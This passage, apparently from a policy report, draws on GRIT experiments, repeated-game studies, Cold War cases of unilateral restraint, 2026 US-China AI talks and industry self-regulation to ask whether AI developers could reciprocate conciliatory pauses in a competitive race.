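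Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University did much of the later work. His 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* found that laboratory research broadly supported GRIT. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reported an experiment in which 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script stated its general intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent when subjects exploited it. Of the other three, one used announcements to deceive, one played tit-for-tat in silence, and one cooperated half the time.

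GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three scripts, and it worked as well on groups as on individuals. The group result matters for companies, which also decide in groups, because Lindskold and Collins noted earlier research in which groups were less conciliatory than individuals. The samples were small: if they were split evenly, only eight groups and eight individuals played against each script.

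In the last ten rounds, all four scripts cooperated every time without announcing it, and by the end GRIT's advantage had disappeared. GRIT may mainly help cooperation start sooner, while consistent cooperation may eventually produce as much cooperation in return.

Two experiments suggest that conciliation can work even on people who aren't already inclined to cooperate, which a developer might reasonably doubt. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors and had them play against a script. The script cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally for the next ten, and always cooperated for the final ten. Both types of subject responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Stone (1996), in *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in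 a Simulated Arms-Race*, also found that both types responded cooperatively to GRIT, but with only 40 subjects, all of whom faced the same strategy.

Unconditional cooperation failed in the 1983 experiment even though no opponent could have been kinder. The competitors rated people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did, and someone with that outlook may see unexplained kindness as a chance to take advantage. The result for tit-for-tat is weaker evidence against that strategy, because ten rounds, after ten of erratic play, may be too few for a subject to notice that a silent opponent is copying them.

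Conciliation also worked after a bad start. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) describes two studies with 200 subjects in total. In the first, the script began by provoking the subject in one of four ways, such as never cooperating, or reacting faster to competition than to cooperation. In the second, it began by sending threats, insults or challenges. When the script then switched to carefully explained conciliation, subjects in both studies became more cooperative. At the end of the second study, it went back to competing without sending any message, and the subjects became highly competitive again. At least in this game, earlier conciliation did little to keep subjects cooperative once the script resumed competing.

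### Announcing, following through and retaliating

GRIT combines several elements, and most of these experiments tested them all together. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, came closest to isolating the effect of the announcement. He had 80 subjects play a six-choice game, which he described to them as an arms race, against either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew more than any other combination. Communication therefore made conciliatory moves more effective. On this evidence, a developer that explains its policy but only copies its rivals would be leaving out the conciliatory moves, which are the more useful part.

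Evidence on following through comes mainly from the deceitful script in Lindskold and Collins's experiment. It included announcements, as GRIT did, but drew less cooperation than GRIT. The script was also competitive, so subjects may have been reacting to their losses as well as to the lies. A cleaner test would compare two scripts that cooperate equally often, only one of which keeps its promises.

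Retaliation's contribution is the least clear. GRIT did better than unconditional cooperation in the 1983 experiment, but it included both retaliation and announcements, and either could explain the result. GRIT may also be no better than plain matching. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) found that a tit-for-tat script and a conciliatory script were both markedly effective in moving subjects towards disarmament in an arms-race game.

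Tit-for-tat has a weakness that may explain part of the disagreement. If two players follow it and both are racing, they will keep copying each other's racing until one of them breaks the pattern. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory studies and studies of relations between countries, and concluded that general reciprocity usually wins an adversary's cooperation if it is combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition. On this reading, the two strategies serve different purposes, and how well each does in an experiment depends partly on whether the players start out stuck in mutual competition.

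Pilisuk's 1984 game also let pairs of real players ask to inspect each other's armaments, or refuse an inspection, before making their moves. In other versions, they could launch a surprise attack. Players used inspection to communicate their intentions, but they also tended to deceive each other when inspection was available. Some attacked first out of fear even when an attack had virtually no chance of success. A right to inspect therefore doesn't produce trust by itself, and frightened players may act in ways the payoffs don't justify.

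### Repeated games without announcements

Economists have run many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two people play for money and usually can't talk. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled many of them in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). After each round in these games, there is a fixed probability, δ, of another round, so neither player knows which round will be the last. δ plays the same role as the discount factor in the models.

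Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperated more in games where, in theory, players can sustain cooperation. But in many of those games, most people still defected. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier show the difference. Suppose a player chooses between racing forever and a grim trigger, and believes with probability p that the other player has chosen the grim trigger. If the other has, the grim trigger earns (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more than racing. If the other always races, the grim trigger earns 1 less than racing because it holds back alone in the first round. The grim trigger is therefore the better choice when p exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

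| Chance of another round (δ) | Average length of the game | Belief needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 rounds | 100% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 rounds | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10 rounds | 6% |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium only for a player who is certain that the other will cooperate, and few people in a real group are that certain. A conciliatory first move probably helps most in the middle rows of the table, because at δ = 0.5 hardly any signal could be strong enough to reassure players, and at δ = 0.9 they need little reassurance.

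When subjects play many such games against new partners, cooperation tends to grow if the required belief is low and decline if it is high. AI developers may get only one race, so they may never reach the settled behaviour that economists usually report.

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added mistakes to the game in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). In most treatments the computer reversed each player's choice with probability one-eighth, and in others with probability one-sixteenth or never. Players saw each other's actual moves but not the intended ones. After each round the chance of another was seven-eighths, for an average of eight rounds.

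With errors that frequent, two people who always try to cooperate have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through eight rounds without one, and a grim trigger would end their cooperation at the first error. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the strategies that did well were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. One lenient strategy is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. An opponent who is trying to cooperate has only a 1 in 64 chance of defecting by error in both of two given rounds.

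As in the models, a player who overlooks too many defections invites cheating. Osgood's rules are forgiving, but they are more lenient about silence than about active exploitation. The first mover continues its plan for a time without any reply, but it responds proportionately to exploitation before resuming the plan.

Companies may also face a harder kind of error than the players in this experiment did. When the computer reversed a player's choice, that player knew about it and could understand why the other retaliated. But if Alder misreads Birch's electricity use and starts racing, Birch knows only that it kept its word and Alder didn't. Birch may well see this as a betrayal, and Alder can't prevent that by being lenient or forgiving unless it first asks Birch about the electricity use.

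### From students to companies

These experiments are good evidence that announcing and sustaining a conciliatory policy can cause another person to cooperate, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will adopt such a policy. In the GRIT experiments the conciliatory player was a script with nothing to lose, while Alder's managers must decide whether to take the first loss. The support for GRIT over tit-for-tat also comes largely from a small circle of researchers using similar games. Betz, for instance, had worked with Lindskold before running his own study.

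Subjects in laboratory games are mostly students playing for small sums. A student who cooperates and gets nothing back loses a few points, and doesn't have to answer to shareholders who can replace him. The competitors in the 1983 experiment were competitive by the standards of a laboratory game, and their response is weak evidence of how a chief executive would respond when his company's valuation depends on staying ahead. An ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma also leaves out much of the fear of falling behind that drove some players in the AI race experiment, because it has no finish line and both players can do well.

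Most of these games also have only two players, so a subject who reciprocates a concession needn't worry that a third player won't. Proportionate retaliation becomes difficult with several rivals, because a developer that restarts a paused training run to punish one of them withdraws its concession from all of them.

The speed of feedback may be the largest difference. In the laboratory, each player sees the other's move as soon as the round ends, so a subject can compare an announcement with the act almost immediately, ten times in one session. Alder and Birch needed 130 days to get from the first announcement to one checked response. Osgood's second rule depends on a record of kept promises, and a developer may lose patience or its chief executive may leave before it has built one.

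For the same reason, the laboratory results don't show how long matching a concession should take. Subjects responded to GRIT within a block of ten rounds. That is ten weeks if a round corresponds to a week, but more than three and a half years if it corresponds to the 130 days of Alder and Birch's exchange. The experiments give no reason to prefer either conversion.

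## Unilateral restraint between states

In the GRIT experiments, the conciliatory first move followed a script. Governments made such moves during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had far more to lose than a student in a laboratory and often took months to respond. The table lists the main cases, with days counted from each announcement.

| First move | Response | Days | Means of checking | Outcome |
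|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 31 March 1958 | US and Britain offer to suspend theirs, 22 August 1958 (pledge) | 144 | Seismographs, air sampling | Soviet tests resume on 30 September, before the Western suspension starts |
| US and British offer, 22 August 1958 | Last Soviet test, 3 November 1958 (act) | 73 | Seismographs, air sampling | Holds until 1 September 1961 |
| Nixon renounces biological weapons, 25 November 1969 | Soviet Union signs a treaty banning them, 10 April 1972 (pledge) | 867 | None | Secret Soviet programme continues for about two decades |
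| Kennedy's speech, 10 June 1963 | Khrushchev offers a limited test ban, 2 July (pledge); both sign the treaty, 5 August | 22; 56 | Seismographs, air sampling, satellites | Treaty enters into force on 10 October 1963; underground tests continue |
| Soviet test moratorium, announced 29 July 1985 | None | Unmatched after 577 | Seismographs, some of them American and near the test site | Soviet tests resume on 26 February 1987 |
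| Bush withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev announces similar withdrawals, 5 October 1991 (pledge) | 8 | None agreed | Large withdrawals; outsiders cannot fully confirm the Russian part |

### The test suspensions of 1958

When the Soviet Union announced its halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, it had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. Stopping then would have set the Americans back much more than the Soviets, and they went ahead with their tests.

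Over the summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, with about ten ships, could detect most explosions. On 22 August, four days after the main American series ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too. The halt would start on 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. Britain made the same offer. All three powers then carried out tests before that date. The United States ran another series in September and October, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after a six-month halt that the West had not matched.

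The Soviet Union also tested on 1 and 3 November, after the Western suspension had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off on testing for the time being. His leniency toward this early defection worked, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years.

Their negotiators never agreed on inspection. New American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the Geneva scientists had thought, and nobody built the control posts. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. By then the suspension held almost entirely because each side expected the other to respond to a test with tests of its own.

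The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens of tests followed that autumn, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September, 14 days after the first Soviet test. Both sides had taken much longer than that to match an offer to stop testing. The United States did not start a series of atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962.

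The suspension was voluntary and the Soviet Union had announced its withdrawal, so it had not cheated. But a test series of that size takes months to prepare, and instruments that detect explosions can't detect the preparations. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy told Americans that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. If an assessor checked only whether Birch was training a model, Alder would be exposed in the same way, because Birch could spend the pause assembling chips and data to use when it ends.

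### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the next few months as a partial test of the theory behind GRIT. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it five days later. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators began work in Moscow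 on 15 July and finished in ten days. Etzioni saw these events as the kind of chain Osgood had proposed.

There are good reasons to doubt that the speech caused all this. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the Western negotiators on 8 June, two days before Kennedy spoke. The agreement on a "hot line" between the two capitals, signed on 20 June, followed months of negotiation. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both governments, giving each a reason to seek agreement. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, and its talks with a Chinese delegation in Moscow failed that July. The United States gave up little with its promise on atmospheric tests, because it had completed a large series the previous autumn.

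The Soviet Union rejected a limited test ban that the United States and Britain proposed in August 1962, but Khrushchev had changed his mind by July 1963. Kennedy's June 1963 speech may have helped by making it easier for him to accept without seeming to give in, but we can't separate its effect from those of the Cuban missile crisis and the Sino-Soviet split on the basis of one episode.

The treaty was quick to negotiate partly because it excluded underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to verify. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year of suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet Union would allow only two or three. Each side could monitor the tests the treaty did ban with its own instruments. But testing moved underground, where the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests. The reciprocal restraint was therefore real and verified,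 but it covered only part of nuclear testing.

### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, and stand its bombers down from alert. He said he would not wait for a treaty, and asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced much the same measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

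The eight-day response was the fastest in the table, probably for three reasons. The failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who controlled thousands of small, portable warheads, so they were responding to the same event. The United States also gave up little, because short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, dissolved that July. Finally, neither leader asked for inspections, a demand that had held up test-ban talks for years.

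The Soviet pledge came within eight days, but withdrawing the weapons took longer. The United States announced in July 1992, nine months after Bush's speech, that it had finished withdrawing its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Russia took over the Soviet promises and brought the weapons home from the other former Soviet republics, whose governments could see them leave. It is less certain what happened to the warheads afterwards. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its pledges, and without inspections neither side could settle the matter.

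The United States took longer to match Gorbachev's halt to testing. It conducted its last test on 23 September 1992, and on 2 October, 363 days after Gorbachev's announcement, Bush signed a law suspending tests. Bush had opposed the restriction, so the response came from Congress rather than from the leader Gorbachev had addressed.

### A moratorium that the United States did not join

On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined. He extended it several times although the United States did not join. By the time the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the United States had carried out more than 20 tests during the halt.

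By most of Osgood's standards, this initiative was well designed. Gorbachev announced it in advance, kept it up for well over a year without a response, and gave up something his armed forces wanted. He also made it unusually easy to check. In July 1986 American scientists working with a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

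President Ronald Reagan's administration had reasons for refusing to stop testing that Gorbachev's restraint could not remove. It wanted to keep testing to develop new weapons and make sure that old ones still worked. It also argued that the Soviet Union had sped up its testing just before stopping, and the administration still had doubts about verification. It responded on the day of Gorbachev's announcement by inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada.

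Better checking would probably not have changed this decision. The administration seems to have preferred testing even if the Soviet Union stopped, whereas a player in the models' assurance game would prefer to stop if the other side did. Likewise, a costly signal from Alder can't make Birch want a pause, even if it changes what Birch believes about Alder.

The signal had more effect on Americans outside the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests, though the measure did not become law.

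The nuclear test cases also share a pattern of timing. The Soviet halts of 1958 and 1985 began when the Soviet Union had just tested heavily and the United States still wanted to test, and the United States ignored both at first. The American offers of August 1958 and June 1963 each followed a large American test series. In 1963 the Soviet Union had also recently finished a series, and that exchange produced a treaty. With so few cases the pattern may be coincidence, but it is what one would expect. A developer that pauses just after completing a model, when its rival is about to start training one, asks its rival to give up more than it gives up itself.

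### Biological weapons and a match that nobody could check

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. It gave up relatively little, because Nixon's advisers thought such weapons unreliable and the country could deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union had opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. It changed its position in March 1971, signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. On paper, this more than matched Nixon's national policy, since it turned that policy into international law.

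Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up a large secret programme, much of it run by an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, about 20 years after the signature.

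The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Routine inspection would have been hard anyway, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and a small building can hold a dangerous quantity of a biological agent.

A signature on a treaty without inspections carries very little information. Suppose American officials had thought the Soviet Union equally likely to comply or cheat, and that 95 per cent of governments intending to comply and 90 per cent of those intending to cheat would sign such a treaty. By Bayes' rule, the signature should have raised their belief in Soviet compliance from 50 per cent to 51. An observer who took the signature to mean that the Soviet Union had reciprocated would have been wrong for two decades, with almost no evidence of the mistake.

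American restraint was also hard to verify. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans were continuing in secret. The United States had in fact stopped, and had turned part of its main laboratory over to cancer research. It got little credit for keeping its word, and the Soviet Union escaped blame for breaking its own. Both mistakes are more likely when states cannot inspect each other's facilities.

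Nixon's policy survived because it had never depended on Soviet compliance. A developer might sensibly choose first moves that likewise don't depend on what others do. An unverifiable promise from Birch does Alder little harm if Alder is withholding a model it considers too dangerous to sell, but Alder may lose a great deal if it gives up a lead because of that promise.

### Gestures that nobody remembers

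Four of the six rows in the table record a genuine response, if later breakdowns are left aside. That share is not a reliable estimate of how often governments match conciliatory moves, because people study these cases for their results or their spectacular failures. A gesture that the other side ignored may get only a paragraph in a diplomatic history, or no mention at all.

Selective coverage can badly distort the apparent success rate of unilateral restraint. Suppose governments made 100 gestures of restraint and their rivals matched 10. If historians wrote about 80 per cent of the matched gestures but only 10 per cent of the unmatched ones, a reader would find 8 successes and 9 failures, and would put the success rate at 47 per cent instead of 10.

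In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men. The United States made no comparable cut, and Khrushchev suspended the reduction in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. More than 60 years later, the United States has still not made the same promise. The Soviet Union made it in 1982, but Russia withdrew it in 1993.

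Some successes are also obscure. Few people now remember that in April 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced parallel cuts in their production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. But treaty signings attract far more attention than concessions that go unanswered, so the historical record is probably biased mostly towards successes.

### Counting every reported act

Event-data studies reduce this bias by counting all the acts that a news source reports, instead of a few chosen cases. Coders note who did what to whom and score each event on a scale from hostile to cooperative, with threats scored as negative and agreements as positive. Adding the scores for each month gives one series for how state A treated state B and another for how B treated A.

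The researcher then estimates how each series depends on the past of both. In its simplest form, the equation for A's behaviour in month t is

A(t) = b × A(t − 1) + c × B(t − 1) + e(t).

These are the three influences in the arms-race model described earlier: inertia (b), A's response to B (c) and everything else (e). A positive c means reciprocity, while a negative c means that A responds to kindness with hostility and to hostility with kindness, which political scientists call bullying or inverse response. Such equations, one for each series and usually with values from several past months, form a vector autoregression.

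With invented values of b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, if B takes a step worth 10 points, A responds with 2 points the next month, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. The responses total 4 points, or 40 per cent of B's step, and half of that comes in the first month. If b is 0.8 instead, A eventually returns all 10 points, but the first half takes about three months. A government with strong habits may therefore respond fully and still appear unresponsive for a while.

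Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman applied this method to the United States, the Soviet Union and China in *Three-Way Street* (1990), using three collections of events, compiled by different researchers, that together covered most of the Cold War. They found that the powers tended to reciprocate, but that much of each government's behaviour simply continued what it had already been doing. They also found triangular effects, in which a government's treatment of one country responded to relations with the other. This much inertia is a reason to sustain initiatives, since a single gesture may be forgotten before the other government adjusts its policy.

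Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse studied the war in Bosnia in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (1997). A computer program coded events from Reuters reports, which let them use intervals shorter than a month. They again found reciprocity, as well as a triangular response in which Serb forces behaved more cooperatively towards the Bosnian government after outside powers had been hostile to the Serbs. This complicates Osgood's advice, because when one side is much stronger, pressure from a third party may achieve more than concessions from the weaker side. A small AI developer facing a large rival could be in that position, with a regulator as the third party.

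Both studies estimate an average tendency over many mostly minor acts, so neither measures how often a government matches a large sacrifice. They also depend on what the press reports, so the Soviet signature of 1972 would count as cooperation, while Biopreparat would not appear in the data. Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's speech in the same month that Kennedy gave it, so monthly data would show both governments becoming friendlier at once, but not which of them moved first or whether both were responding to something else.

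### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. After President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a new formal dialogue. At their Washington summit of 23 to 25 September, Trump and President Xi Jinping then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each country could contact the other about AI incidents.

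The two official accounts differ slightly on the dialogue's name and timing. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says its next exchange "will occur in November 2026". The White House fact sheet calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises an exchange by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what the governments would have to tell each other.

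On AI, each side agreed only to talk and, in principle, to share information about some incidents. Neither promised to slow a project, admit inspectors, or stop buying or restricting chips. The trade terms from the same summit were much more specific. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the fact sheet, lists better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. Anyone with customs figures can check whether those promises have been kept. By contrast, a government that reports no AI incidents may have had none, or may have decided that the ones it had didn't qualify.

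The channel could still become valuable. A government that reports a serious accident reveals something about its capabilities and mistakes, so a prompt report would be a costly signal. Berkowitz wrote that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hot line. The 1963 hot line agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened 71 days after the two governments signed. On 10 November 2026, 46 days after the White House published its fact sheet, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

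Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not act on its own in major military operations. According to China, Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

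The leaders did exchange views in November, within the time they had set. It is unclear whether officials also met for the dialogue, with its own agenda, and leaders can't do the technical work Bessent had described in a summit conversation. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the understanding on military decisions is hard to verify, because neither country can see from outside whether a human or a program chose a target in the other's command system.

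Days before the meeting, however, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An event-data coder would record both friendly statements and hostile acts for November. If reciprocity between the two countries is mainly specific, China is more likely to respond in kind to the chip restrictions than to the talks, because the restrictions have a measurable cost and an obvious counterpart in China's controls on critical minerals.

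Trump also limited how far the dialogue could go. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow global regulation that restrained AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

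### Britain's proposed compact

Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for just such an international agreement. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The text in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

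- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham's main concern was AI that builds its own successors with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

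Britain offered to help other countries test models with the institute's experts, and Burnham promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. These contributions are useful but involve no restraint by Britain, which has little frontier development of its own to hold back, since its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, compared the role Burnham wants with Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Macmillan's Britain had nuclear weapons and had stopped testing them in 1958 along with the United States, while Burnham is asking other countries to accept limits that would fall mostly on them.

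Burnham needs the United States and China to agree to the compact, and few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico analysis reported in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The analysis suggested that he would probably avoid any major step in Miami and start private talks instead. One person familiar with the discussions described the likely approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". A coalition could agree on tests and incident reports without Washington or Beijing, but it couldn't set the pace of development in countries that stayed out.

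The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham's appeal. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported him saying that waiting until then would be too slow. In early December 2026 the proposal was only days old, so it meant little that neither power had formally replied. Trump's rejection of global regulation in Shenzhen was a better guide to what Burnham could expect from Washington.

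## Voluntary programmes in other industries

If governments can't agree on limits, AI developers can still make promises to each other. Companies and scientists in other risky fields have done this for decades, sometimes after an accident at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. Researchers have measured some of the results.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

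*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme demanded. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. One code called for continuing reductions in waste, and a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The industry's association said it would expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

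This made it easy to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A firm outside the programme would gain from any improvement in the industry's reputation without spending anything. A member could make no effort and still point to its membership after an accident. Economists call such hidden shirking moral hazard. They also warn of adverse selection, which here would mean that the programme attracted the dirtiest firms, because they had the most to gain from looking like everyone else.

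King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, using emissions that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

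Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, as expected of companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. Membership was therefore close to the reverse of a costly signal, because the less trustworthy firms were more willing to join.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. Controlling for fixed differences between firms made the gap statistically insignificant, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

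The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. If so, signing a pledge can relieve a firm of pressure that would have made it improve.

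Members may still have differed from non-members in ways that King and Lenox could not observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join the programme, which would make its Louisiana plant a participant too. But that pressure would give Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a change in pollution there is more likely to be an effect of membership.

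Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft of their paper, which used a smaller sample, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations and no average effect in others. The method also assumes that a firm which learns to pollute less at one plant doesn't use the same technique at its others. Still, neither version found that members cut pollution more than comparable firms.

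The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

Pollution and accidents may differ because of who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours. A programme that spreads good advice can help a firm do what already serves its interests, but may not persuade it to pay for other people's safety. An AI developer might likewise learn from its rivals how to protect its models from theft, which would hurt the developer, and still neglect dangers mainly to the public.

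The chemical industry eventually tightened its rules. After criticism of the industry's record, a representative told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new mandatory security programme included outside verification. In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. This came about 16 years after members made their shared pledge. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. They could do that research only because the law already required factories to publish their emissions.

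### Nuclear companies that inspected each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants.

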